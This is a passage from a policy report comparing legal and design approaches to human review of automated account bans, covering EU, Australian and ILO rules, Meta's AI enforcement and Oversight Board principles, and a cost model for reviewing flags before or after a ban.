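Since February 2025, Australia's Fair Work Act has protected "employee-like" platform workers against unfair deactivation once they have worked regularly for six months. Under the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, the platform needs a valid reason, must tell the worker what it is, and must allow a reply, which a person considers before the deactivation becomes final. The Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, can order a platform to reactivate an account, but a platform that followed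 the code has a complete defence. Under the Act, a suspension of up to seven business days is not unfair if the platform reasonably suspects fraud or a danger to someone's safety.

The new global standard requires less. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour treaties, adopted Convention 193, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*. Article 15 gives workers an explanation and a review of automated suspensions and deactivations, with "appropriate human involvement", but only on request, so software may close the account first. De Stefano reads "review" as requiring a person who can hear the worker, examine the facts and reverse the result, since a second automated check might only repeat the first. Bot Populi, a site on digital policy, objects that the text does not require substantive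 human review and leaves unclear whether it covers decisions made partly by software and partly by people. The EU directive avoids the second problem because Article 10(5) applies whatever part software played. The convention will bind only countries that ratify it, and will enter into force a year after the second ratification.

### Rules that require a hearing first

Other European rules guarantee that the user is heard before a ban but don't expressly require a person to decide. On 29 July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on two cases against Facebook, which had deleted users' posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily restricted their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could set rules stricter than the criminal law, but it struck down the relevant terms as unfair because they did not guarantee users a proper procedure.

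The court's ruling is one of the clearest judicial statements that banning an account calls for more care than removing a post. Facebook could remove a post without warning, as long as it told the user promptly afterwards and reconsidered the removal if the user objected. Before blocking an account, it had to tell the user what it intended to do, give the reason and allow a reply, except in a few narrowly defined situations. The court did not specify who must read the reply. It reached its decision by weighing users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business.

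Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives media organisations a similar right on the largest platforms. A media organisation must first declare to the platform that, among other things, it is editorially independent and subject to regulation or a recognised system of self-regulation. If the platform then intends to suspend its service to that organisation for breaking the platform's terms, it must send its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. The right also covers decisions to make the organisation's content less visible. It does not apply to illegal content, or to measures taken under certain other duties, such as protecting children.

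| Rule | What must happen before the ban | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decision, with written reasons by the day it takes effect | Take the decision, then be available to discuss it |
| Seattle ordinance | A written policy related to safety and efficiency | The contested clauses don't specify |
| Australian code | Reasons and a chance to reply | Consider the reply |
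| ILO Convention 193 | No hearing or human decision | Be involved in a review, if the worker asks |
| German Facebook rulings | Notice, reasons and a chance to reply | Not specified |
| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Reasons and 24 hours to reply | Not specified |

A hearing lets the user supply facts that the platform lacks, such as that the account was hijacked or a post was ironic, while a human decision means that a person can make an exception and answer for it. Users may get one without the other. An EU courier may get a decision from a person who has never heard the courier's side, and a German Facebook user may have their reply read by software. If only one were available, a hearing would probably prevent more wrongful bans where the file is misleading, as the activity log was in the No Kings case. A human decision matters more when the facts are clear but the penalty seems too harsh.

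### Creators, sellers and ordinary users

The directive covers only platforms that organise work. Its recitals exclude services that merely help providers reach customers and those whose main purpose is to share assets, such as short-term rentals. Lettings through Airbnb therefore fall outside the definition, although news reports often name it among the platforms affected. A video creator or an online shop owner can lose their whole income when an account is closed and still have no right to a human decision under this law.

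It is hard to justify protecting platform workers but not creators on the basis of harm alone. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a blog article about Convention 193, argues that human review is needed when an automated system materially influences a decision that threatens someone's livelihood and the person can't effectively challenge it. The article calls for extending protection to workers in conventional companies, but its reasoning applies equally well to many creators. The Colorado woman who told Denver7 she had once earned more than $5,000 a month through social media had more at stake than someone who delivers meals on Sundays.

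The article also warns against taking the comparison too far. It cites the labour lawyer David Cabrelli, who argues that labour law rests on several justifications, not just one kind of vulnerability. Control is one of these justifications. A delivery platform may set the price, assign the job and monitor how the worker does it, so it resembles an employer and arguably takes on some of an employer's duties. YouTube and Etsy do much less of this. A shop owner may also sell through their own website, although a shop that gets nearly all its customers from one platform has little choice.

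Under the EU's 2019 regulation on business users, a platform that intends to end its whole service to a seller must normally give reasons and 30 days' notice, with exceptions for repeated violations and legal obligations. For a seller with stock to clear, 30 days may be worth more than a quick human decision. Many creators could also claim this protection if they sell to consumers through the platform, but it is less clear whether those who live on a share of advertising revenue could.

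The argument from lost income mostly doesn't apply to ordinary users, but a ban can still harm them in other ways. Someone whom Meta wrongly accuses of posting child abuse material has a strong claim to a human decision, whether or not they earn money from the account. The argument about unappealed bans also applies fully to ordinary users, and perhaps more strongly, because people with no income at stake have less reason to spend weeks on an appeal. The case for human review beforehand is weaker for a one-day suspension after a seventh strike. The suspension would often end before a careful reviewer had finished, and the review would take time that more serious cases need.

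### The objection from scale

The companies' own figures weaken the objection that work platforms have too many cases for people to decide. Amazon told the court in New York that it deactivates about 2.9% of its 73,400 couriers, which Streetsblog NYC calculates as roughly 2,100 people. If that is an annual figure, it comes to about six a day, and one employee could spend an hour on each. Instacart deactivated around 600 of its 12,000 workers in the past year, fewer than two a day, and Infobae reports that the company already promises a human review of the final decision. The EU rule creates more work than this, because it also covers short restrictions, which are probably much more common than deactivations.

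On social media, however, requiring a person to decide every account closure would be impractical. Facebook closes roughly 12 million fake accounts every day. Spending one minute on each would take 200,000 hours a day, or 25,000 reviewers working eight hours each. Nearly all of that effort would go to accounts with no genuine user, and the delay would help spammers and fraudsters.

Supporters can reply by limiting the duty to established accounts, such as those at least six months old with regular, genuine use. Some laws already set similar limits. Australia protects workers only after six months, and Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act applies only to organisations that have made a declaration. The remaining caseload would still be large. At five minutes each, reviewing the 756,000 suspected under-16 accounts that Meta removed in Australia would take 63,000 hours, or about 35 full-time reviewers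 for a year. The 10.9 million accounts that Meta removed in 2025 for links to scam centres would have needed about 500 reviewers, even if every one had counted as established. Five minutes is too short to read a long strike history and a user's reply. Half an hour each would require six times as many reviewers, or about 3,000 for the scam-centre accounts. They would be expensive, but a company of Meta's size could afford them.

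Limiting the rule to established accounts would give genuine newcomers less protection, including anyone starting again after a wrongful ban. It would also make old accounts more valuable to criminals, who already hijack them because other users trust them. A platform needs to stop a hijacked account with 50,000 followers within minutes. The rule would therefore need something like Australia's short suspension, so that software could lock an account for a few days while a person decides whether to close it. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive doesn't allow even that as a purely automated step, because a lock that stops someone from working is itself a restriction.

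## The case for automated bans with a person hearing the appeal

Software can close an account within seconds of detecting a violation, and a person can look at the case later if the user objects. Supporters accept that software will make some mistakes, but argue that the same number of reviewers will correct more of them by studying a few contested bans than by approving every ban in advance.

### Why contested bans deserve the attention

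Speed matters most when an account is harming other people. Meta (2026) describes a hijacking that one of its newer AI systems prevented. The account suddenly had a new password, an edited profile and a login from a new location. According to Meta, each change alone would have looked harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI identified the combination as a threat. Requiring a human to decide first would have given the hijacker more time and might have made the decision less accurate.

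Appeals also help a platform find its mistakes. Suppose software closes 10,000 accounts in a day and 200 of those closures are wrong. Reviewers who check every case will find one error in 50. Most spammers don't appeal, because opening a new account is easier. If half of the wrongly banned users appeal but only 3% of the others do, reviewers get 394 appeals, of which 100 are justified, or about one in four. In the time it would take to spend one minute on every ban, they can spend 25 minutes on each appeal.

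The other 100 wrongly banned users never appeal and stay banned. The advantage also shrinks if guilty users start to appeal as often as innocent ones, which could happen if spammers automate their appeals.

An appeal also gives users a hearing, which they may not get when a person makes the initial decision. In *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, a study of EU moderation law, Enarsson (2025) writes that software can handle far more content and spares moderators some of the disturbing material, while people are better at judging intent, irony and cultural nuance. Newer AI models have probably narrowed the gap in judgment.

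### The route from notice to outside ruling

EU law already follows this model for most online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets software impose a ban, then gives the user several ways to contest it.

The platform must first send the user a statement of reasons under Article 17. The statement is due by the time the ban takes effect, provided the platform has the user's electronic contact details. It must set out the facts behind the decision, the law or term the user broke, and the ways to challenge the ban. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision. The duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so most spammers get no explanation.

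Telling users that a decision was automated does not necessarily explain why it was made. Enarsson quotes an entry by TikTok in the European Commission's public database of these statements. In it, TikTok discloses that it used automation both to detect a hate speech violation and to decide what to do about it, but does not identify the offending words. A user who received only that text would know to ask for a person to review the decision but not what to argue, though the actual notice may have included more detail.

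The second step is an internal complaint under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*. Filing is free, and users have at least six months from the day the platform informs them of the decision. The platform must reverse the ban if the complaint shows that the content broke no rule, or contains information indicating that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". Users can therefore admit to a violation and still argue that losing the account is too harsh.

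Article 20 requires platforms to decide appeals in a timely manner but sets no specific deadline. It covers bans based on information the user provided, so it is unclear whether it also covers bans based purely on behaviour, such as opening pages too quickly. Small companies are mostly exempt from this step and the next one, but they must still give reasons for a ban.

The third step is out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21. The user can choose any body certified by a national regulator for this kind of dispute, apparently without complaining to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It can charge the user no more than a nominal fee, and the platform pays the costs if the user wins. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the ruling does not bind it, so a user who needs an enforceable order still has to go to court.

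### Whether a person must read each complaint

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Scholars disagree about whether this entitles every complainant to have a person look at their case.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the DSA does not require a person to review every complaint. They think the word "supervision" allows staff to oversee the process without examining each one. They also cite Recital 58, which calls for complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used", and read this as requiring review of the system rather than of every complaint.

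Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is that a universal right to human review would produce poor reviews. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and even the fraction that users contest could overwhelm its staff. Moderators already work to demanding quotas, and more cases would lead them to approve more of the software's decisions without thinking. Griffin and Stallman doubt that having a badly paid worker glance at a user's post serves anyone's dignity.

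Enarsson reads the DSA as requiring human review only once a user contests a decision. She compares this with the restriction on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

Enarsson's reading better fits the second half of Article 20(6), where "decisions" refers to the reasoned decisions that platforms send to individual complainants. If software rejects a complaint while staff check a sample of other cases, it is hard to see how that decision was not solely automated. Griffin and Stallman's reading better explains why lawmakers wrote "supervision" when they could have required a person to decide. Enarsson noted in 2025 that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet given clear guidance on the DSA's moderation duties.

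Scale is a weaker objection to human review of appeals than to human review of bans. Platforms decided about 45 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work*, a personal blog. At five minutes each, those complaints would take roughly 4,200 full-time reviewers across all the platforms counted. Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators worldwide when Griffin and Stallman wrote. The 45 million also include complaints about single posts and comments, so appeals against account bans would need only some of the 4,200 reviewers.

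On account bans, the two sides disagree more about what the law requires than about what platforms should do. Griffin and Stallman think that anyone who completely loses access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. They also think the user should be able to communicate with that person, and that the platform should correct the training data behind any wrongful ban. They see this as good policy, while Enarsson reads the law as already requiring human review of a contested ban.

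The Copyright Directive of 2019 is one of two other EU laws that mention human involvement more explicitly than the DSA. Article 17(9) covers platforms that block or remove uploads at the request of rights holders. They must offer users a complaint procedure, and decisions to block or remove an upload "shall be subject to human review". Griffin and Stallman's side can point out that lawmakers required human review in this directive but chose looser wording for the DSA three years later.

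The Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 normally requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order from a national authority. If platforms also use their own technical tools against such content, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, in particular "human oversight and verification", to avoid removing lawful material. This duty applies even if nobody complains. The regulation doesn't specify whether a person must verify each removal.

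Both laws protect content but not accounts. The odd result is that someone who loses a video over a background song has a clearer right to human review than someone who loses a whole channel for alleged hate speech.

### Meta's plans for 2026 and after

Meta announced in March 2026 that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. It will switch to the AI in each area only after the AI has consistently performed better than Meta's existing methods. In early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

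According to the announcement, people will still have "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, which could mean little more than advising on difficult cases. Meta's policy page of 19 March goes further and gives expert teams "the final decision" on these appeals. If Meta follows that version everywhere, users outside the EU will have people decide their appeals, which even EU law may not guarantee.

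In comments to the Oversight Board, however, many users wrote that Meta seemed to have rejected their appeals automatically, sometimes within moments. The Board calls these accounts anecdotal, and because it opened the case in January 2026, many may describe appeals that Meta handled before its March statement. But a person is unlikely to have read the file before a rejection that fast. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how long its reviewers spend on each appeal.

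Language may also become a problem. Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Software can now ban people who write in languages that few of Meta's reviewers read. Machine translation will help, but it may lose the slang or irony that the appeal is about. Meta plans to strengthen its specialised internal teams around the world, and how useful human review is to these users will depend partly on the languages those teams know.

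Meta also uses an AI support assistant that can show users why the company removed their content and help them follow an appeal. Meta has begun to offer the assistant to people who can't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member Michael McConnell welcomes the assistant but also describes users who are "desperate to find a human being" to listen to them. Explaining a mistake clearly does not help users much unless someone can also correct it.

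### The Oversight Board's principles on appeals

In its June 2026 decision on the man who threatened a journalist, the Board said users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal an account ban. To write them, users need continued access to the platform's justification and to any exceptions that might apply. The Board also suggested that platforms try labels such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting", which would help users who don't know how to make a legal argument.

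The Board also considers an appeal ineffective if the platform reruns the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants platforms to use better AI models to make appeal reviews more accurate and complete, but those reviews should take the user's written reasons into account, and platforms should prioritise human review in "edge cases". This matters most when a platform terminates an account for a single violation, because one automated error can remove the whole account.

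This is less than Meta says it already does, since it promises on its policy page that a person will decide every appeal against a disabled account. The Board does not define an edge case, and the software's confidence would be a poor way to identify one. In a hijacking like the one the Colorado woman described, a classifier could label the images correctly and with high confidence, and only the owner's explanation would show that the case was difficult. A plausible new fact from the user should therefore be enough to bring in a person.

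The Board made no formal recommendations in this pilot case, although several news reports described the principles as recommendations, among them Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026) and MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* noted that the absence of formal recommendations left it unclear whether Meta planned any substantial changes.

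Meta also used the word "recommendations" in a statement quoted by MediaPost, which welcomed the decision and promised initial responses after a review. A few weeks later, Meta had still not formally responded, according to *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*, a report by the Baltimore television station WMAR-2 News. The Board expects to issue formal recommendations in later account cases, and the Iron Guard case it announced in December may be the first opportunity. Users still can't appeal account bans to the Board themselves.

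### What makes an appeal work

Banned users can't appeal if the form is only available inside the closed account. The Board wants users to keep access to the appeal and the reasons for the ban after a permanent ban, for instance through a status page. If an account was hijacked, the intruder may have changed the email address and would then receive the notice, so the platform should also write to the previous address.

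Article 12 of the DSA may help users who can't reach a platform. The article, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online services to provide a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. It does not oblige the person who responds to decide an appeal, but they could at least direct the user to the right form.

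Users also need enough detail about an accusation to answer it. Two women, one of whom occasionally works at a preschool, told WMAR-2 News that Instagram had disabled their accounts over alleged child exploitation and refused to give details, citing privacy and security. Both got their accounts back after the station contacted Meta. A platform shouldn't send a user an illegal image, but it can disclose when the image was uploaded, from what kind of device, and whether it was in a post or a private message. That may be enough for an innocent user to show that someone else was responsible.

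In fraud cases, even these details might help offenders avoid detection. The platform could then show them to an independent reviewer but not to the user. This rarely works at present. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under Article 21, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases.

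The person who decides the appeal should not have made the original decision, because people find it hard to recognise their own mistakes. Article 20 does not expressly require this separation. Even a different reviewer may defer to the first result if it appears at the top of the file. The platform could show the reviewer the evidence and the user's explanation first, and reveal the software's result only after the reviewer has decided.

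Finally, the reviewer needs the power to reopen the account with its posts, contacts and followers, cancel the strikes that led to the ban, and restore any linked accounts that were banned with it. The platform must therefore keep the user's data for as long as an appeal is possible. The reviewer should also be able to replace the ban with a milder penalty.

### When the harm comes before the appeal

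Supporters can reply to the objection that an appeal comes too late by pointing out that waiting also does harm, mostly to other people. In the earlier example, waiting one day for a human decision would leave 9,800 accounts that deserved closure open for another day. If software acts first and reviewers decide appeals within two days, the 100 users who appeal successfully lose up to 200 days of access in total. That loss seems acceptable when the 9,800 accounts belong to scammers, although the 100 wrongly banned users who never appeal lose far more.

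Automated bans are harder to justify when the decision depends on interpreting a lawful post, because mistakes are more likely and leaving the account up for another day may do little harm. The platform can often hide the disputed post at once and leave the account open until a person decides whether to ban it. Credible threats are an exception, since the person threatened may be in danger if the account stays active.

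Platforms can also avoid much of the harm by using a temporary lock for all automated bans, not just suspected hijackings. The lock would still interrupt the user's access, but the platform would terminate the account only after the user had lost an appeal or missed the deadline to file one. During the lock, the user could still download photos and contacts, unless that would help a suspected hijacker.

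An appeal doesn't protect people who need uninterrupted access to their accounts. A decision the next morning would have been useless to the No Kings Coalition on its day of protests. The National reported that the Oversight Board said it was unclear why Meta's election work had not led to a much quicker solution. For accounts like this, checks before a suspension, such as Meta's cross-check programme, are a better safeguard than an appeal.

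A firm deadline for appeals would help people who make their living through their accounts more than the DSA's requirement that platforms handle complaints in a timely manner. The European Media Freedom Act already makes the largest platforms prioritise complaints from media organisations, and platforms could do the same for users who earn money through their accounts. If a decision still took weeks, platforms could compensate users who were wrongly banned. That would not save a business that had already closed, but it would give platforms a reason to hire enough reviewers.

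## The case for supervising the system instead of each ban

Prior review and appeals both assign a person to individual bans. A third approach has people measure how often the software is wrong, find out why, and change it. Its supporters expect this to prevent more wrongful bans than the same staff could correct one at a time, though some would still assign a person to each case where a user loses a whole account.

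### Why Douek rejects the courtroom model

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made the best-known version of this argument. Platforms make so many decisions that some will always be wrong, so Douek (2021) asks in *Governing Online Speech* what error rate is reasonable and which kind of error to prefer. The weaker the evidence a platform requires to close an account, the more offenders it stops and the more innocent people it bans.

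Douek gave an example on the technology policy podcast *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022). Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned ads for masks, and its enforcement also affected volunteers who were making masks. Less strict enforcement would have spared more volunteers but let through more ads, some perhaps for counterfeit masks. An appeal can help a particular volunteer, but someone still has to decide how strict the system should be.

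In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) criticises lawmakers for treating platforms like courts, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and users who object get a hearing. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" because the most important decisions come earlier. For account bans, those would include the thresholds, strike rules and range of penalties.

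Appeals are also a poor guide to where a platform goes wrong. Douek told Hendrix that the Oversight Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own content Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's content removed. Users care more about their own posts, so the ratio doesn't mean that Facebook is 20 times less accurate when it removes posts than when it leaves them up. A platform that relied only on appeals would learn far more about wrongful bans than about the scammers it had missed.

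Some errors start outside the moderation team. Douek pointed to press reports that other Facebook teams, such as those responsible for lobbying or growth, had interfered in enforcement decisions. Appeals could undo these decisions only one at a time, and only for users who appealed. Douek would separate these teams from the moderation team and require annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits.

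Douek is mostly concerned with posts, and one of the arguments works much less well for accounts. Douek sees little value in re-examining a Facebook post six months later, when the world has moved on. But someone Facebook wrongly banned still has no account after six months.

In a published reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) agrees that perfection is impossible and that individual appeals often come too late. But she objects that individual cases are part of the system, so choosing between the two makes no sense and could undo protections that advocates fought hard to win. The case of the threatened journalist supports this. The Oversight Board examined one account closely and exposed Meta's delay in reviewing the threats, which a random sample of completed bans could easily have missed.

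### A smaller number of better reviewers

In their Verfassungsblog article, Griffin and Stallman apply similar reasoning to the DSA and read its complaint rules as requiring supervision of the system. They want policy experts to review statistically representative samples of decisions and give detailed feedback. They think a small, well-trained and well-paid team would improve the software more than many people working to quotas.

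These experts would need to know what triggered each flag, and the software would need to learn from their answers. Griffin and Stallman give the example of software that can't distinguish news reports about terrorism from terrorist recruitment. Restoring a news report fixes one error, but a reviewer who identifies the features that distinguish reporting from recruitment can help prevent many similar ones. Some faults are in the reference material, such as a database of copyrighted files that wrongly includes something anyone may use. Correcting the database is more useful than deciding the resulting complaints one by one.

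Griffin and Stallman would also let experts move staff to where the risks are greatest, such as political misinformation before a close election, and watch for groups that abuse the complaint system. But they would keep the appeal to a human for most people who lose a whole account.

Article 20 of the DSA deals with complaints, so even if their reading is right and it calls for expert supervision, it doesn't oblige platforms to sample the bans that nobody contests.

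### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that lawmakers often require a person in an automated decision without saying what that person should achieve. They identify nine roles the person could play. They take no position on which decisions need a person, so the last column below is this report's application of their list to account bans.

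| Role | What the person would do | Does it take a person in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Mainly for unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Stop the software when it malfunctions | No, but someone must be watching |
| Justification | Give reasons that the user can accept or contest | Perhaps, in serious cases |
| Dignity | Show respect by having a human judge a human | Yes, on the strongest view |
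| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No, a manager can answer for the system |
| Stand-in | Show that the platform has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the software down | No, a cap on bans per hour would do |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Yes, but this is a poor reason |
| Interface | Help the user understand and use the system | Only when the user asks |

Bias is the clearest example of a fault that individual review can miss. A reviewer who sees one wrongful ban of an Arabic speaker would have to compare many cases to tell whether Arabic speakers are wrongly banned more often than others.

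Platforms can also go wrong by holding the reviewer accountable. Crootof and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its designers. A moderator with 30 seconds per case and no say over the software could easily become one.

Dignity is harder to protect by reviewing only a sample of decisions. Griffin and Stallman's doubts about the dignity argument are probably justified for most posts, but less so when a platform falsely accuses someone of a serious crime. Crootof and colleagues describe a weaker version of the argument, in which a human reviewer matters because they can consider individual circumstances and let the user contest the decision. A careful appeal could be enough to satisfy that version.

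Their example of what happens without error correction comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. With no human involved, the program sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged those who failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

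Both sides can use these numbers. Human review seems to have prevented many false accusations, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. But even with review, the error rate was higher than any agency should accept, and the reviewers could not fix a procedure that treated people who didn't respond as guilty. Checking 50 random cases in the first month would probably have shown that the agency had to stop the program.

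### How to supervise the software

The basic control is the confidence threshold, which works only if the software's scores are accurate. If a classifier gives 1,000 accounts a 99% chance of having broken a rule, about 990 of them should have broken it. If experts find that only 940 did, the platform should recalibrate the scores or stop acting on them alone.

Thresholds also determine where reviewers spend their time. Facebook (2020) described a system called CLARA, which estimated how confident the company could be in a decision and requested further reviews only when that confidence was too low. In an illustration with simulated mistakes, this gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than assigning reviews at random. But it doesn't request further reviews of mistakes made with high confidence, such as a ban over images that a hijacker uploaded. A platform must therefore also check some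 of the bans it is most confident in.

The next safeguard is to let software act alone only on the kinds of cases where it has proved reliable. Meta says that each model must meet specific accuracy benchmarks before release, and that it then monitors the model continuously for unexpected changes. Its announcement doesn't give the benchmarks. Meta also says that AI must consistently beat the existing systems, but if those were wrong in 10% of cases, a new one that was wrong in 9% would pass. For account bans, a platform should also set an absolute limit on the error rate, and it should test the model on each rule separately, since a model that detects spam well may be poor at recognizing irony.

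After release, the platform needs experts to check random samples of its bans. If they check 1,000 bans and find 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. At half an hour per case, the check takes 500 hours, roughly a month's work for three people, whether the platform closes 100,000 accounts in that time or 10 million.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 95% of bans concern English-language accounts, with an error rate of 1.5%, and the other 5% concern accounts in a smaller language, with an error rate of 11.5%, the overall rate is 2%. A random sample of 1,000 bans would include only about 50 from the smaller language, too few to measure its error rate well. The platform can fix this with stratified sampling, drawing a separate sample from each group. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*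 (2023) applies this method to the accuracy figures that the DSA requires.

Such gaps are a realistic worry. EFF, an American digital rights group, says that companies have hired a limited number of annotators who speak the relevant languages, and that LGBTQ+ content has repeatedly been misclassified as adult material. But errors can be hard to measure by group. A platform usually knows what language an account uses, but it may not know a user's religion or sexuality and arguably shouldn't try to find out.

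The experts also need to record what kind of error they find. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide for moderation professionals, distinguishes false positives, in which a platform acts when it shouldn't, from false negatives, in which it fails to act when it should. It also lists cases in which the platform was right to act but took the wrong action. A termination that should have been a week's suspension is an error of this last kind, but experts who ask only whether the user broke a rule will count it as correct. They will also miss some errors if they see only the evidence that the software used, so the platform should ask users in part of the sample for their side.

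Appeals add information that random samples lack. TSPA's *User Appeals* notes that appeals reveal how well users understand the rules. A successful appeal also gives the platform an error to trace. If software closed an account because it mistook a football club's badge for an extremist symbol, engineers can correct the reference image and look for other accounts it closed because of the same mistake.

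### When it pays to review first

Good measurements also help a platform decide which bans a person should check in advance. A simple cost comparison shows how. It uses six quantities:

- q is the chance that a flag is wrong.
- r is the share of wrong flags that a reviewer catches.
- L is the loss from a wrongful ban.
- c is the cost of a review.
- h is the harm that a guilty account does in each hour it stays open.
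- t is the number of hours until the review.

If software bans at once, the average cost is q × L, because a share q of the users are innocent and each loses L. If a person reviews first, the platform pays c for every flag. The reviewer still misses some innocent users, which costs q × (1 − r) × L, and the guilty accounts do harm worth (1 − q) × h × t during the wait. Assuming that reviewers never free the guilty, review before acting is cheaper than an immediate ban when

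q × r × L > c + (1 − q) × h × t

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is what the review and the wait cost.

In a hypothetical case of a new account that looks like spam, q is 0.01, r is 0.8, L is 50 and c is 5. Review then saves an average of 0.40 per flag and costs at least 5, so an immediate ban is better even if the account would do no harm during the wait. With the same r, L and c, review would be worth its cost only if more than one flag in eight were wrong.

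For a ten-year-old account that software has flagged for a serious offence, suppose q = 0.2, r = 0.8, L = 5,000, c = 5, h = 100 and t = 24. Review saves 800, but waiting a day for it costs 1,925. The immediate ban is again the cheaper option, even though one in five people banned is innocent. Review would be cheaper only if it came within about ten hours.

A temporary freeze, like the lock discussed earlier, avoids this choice as long as a person reviews the account promptly. Suppose that the freeze costs an innocent user 20 and stops all harm from a guilty one. The average costs per flag are then:

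| Option | Review | Harm during the wait | Cost of the freeze | Wrongful bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave open, then review | 5 | 1,920 | 0 | 200 | 2,125 |
| Freeze, then review | 5 | 0 | 4 | 200 | 209 |

With these figures, a freeze followed by review is better than an immediate ban when more than about one flag in 800 is wrong. Software that is right 99% of the time is therefore reliable enough to close the spam account by itself, but not the old account. A platform that uses a single confidence threshold for both would either waste reviewers' time on spam or ban too many established users.

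Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues reach a similar position without the arithmetic in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*. They are members of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety. They write that, ideally, a human would review an established, human-run account before a platform permanently banned it. They accept bulk sanctions against scripted accounts, because one person can create hundreds of those per second and each review is expensive. They would also consider temporary restrictions during review, depending on the rights and risks of everyone involved.

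A freeze isn't always the best option. Suppose the old account belongs to a campaign group in the week before an election, and the flag concerns a borderline post that does little harm. If freezing the account does 500 units of harm to an innocent group and leaving it open does only 1 unit an hour, the average harm is 305 units with a freeze and about 224 without one. The platform should therefore leave the account open while it reviews the flag.

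The freeze also has to be short. If the review takes three months, an innocent user loses far more than 20, and the freeze becomes a ban that nobody decided on. Platforms should publish a deadline for reviews and report how often they miss it. For platform workers in the EU, the Platform Work Directive rules out even a brief automated freeze.

### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest difficulty is estimating L. A platform can estimate lost earnings, but it can't easily put a price on a false accusation or the loss of a dead relative's messages. Followers lose something too. An average L also understates the harm to people for whom a ban is a disaster.

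The comparison adds up losses that fall on different people. The platform pays for the review, innocent users bear the wrongful bans, and victims bear the harm from guilty accounts. Suppose a wrongful ban of the old account costs the user 5,000 but the platform only 10 in lost revenue. A review then saves the platform 1.60 and costs it 5, so the platform has no financial reason to employ the reviewer. This is a good argument for legal duties or compensation, and it applies equally to a platform that measures its errors perfectly.

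Real reviewers also clear some guilty users. If they reopened 5% of the guilty old accounts, and each then caused further harm of 2,000, the cost of the freeze would rise from 209 to 289, still the lowest of the options. The result depends much more on how many wrong flags the reviewers catch. If they mostly approve what the software proposes and catch only 10%, the cost of the freeze is 909, only slightly lower than that of an immediate ban.

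Appeals would make an immediate ban less harmful, since some innocent users would get their accounts back. The comparison also treats each flag as a separate event, but a faulty software update can produce thousands of wrongful bans in an hour. The queue for review would then grow just when users most needed a quick answer. The people supervising the system have to notice the sudden increase in bans and switch the software off.

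### The person wrongly banned

The obvious objection is that high average accuracy doesn't help the people who are wrongly banned. If a platform closes a million accounts in a year and is right 99.9% of the time, it still bans 1,000 innocent people.

Supporters can reply that better software helps people who will never know they were at risk. In the earlier example of 10,000 bans a day, 200 were wrong and appeals corrected 100. Halving the error rate would also spare 100 people, without their losing time or having to appeal. If half of the remaining 100 then appealed successfully, only 50 would stay wrongly banned.

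System-level correction can also fix past mistakes, including those affecting people who never complained. According to a 2017 news report cited by Crootof and colleagues, Michigan reversed 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million. A platform that finds a faulty rule or reference image could likewise reopen every account it closed because of it. This works only when the errors share a cause that the platform can trace, so it won't help someone whose joke the software misread in a one-off error.

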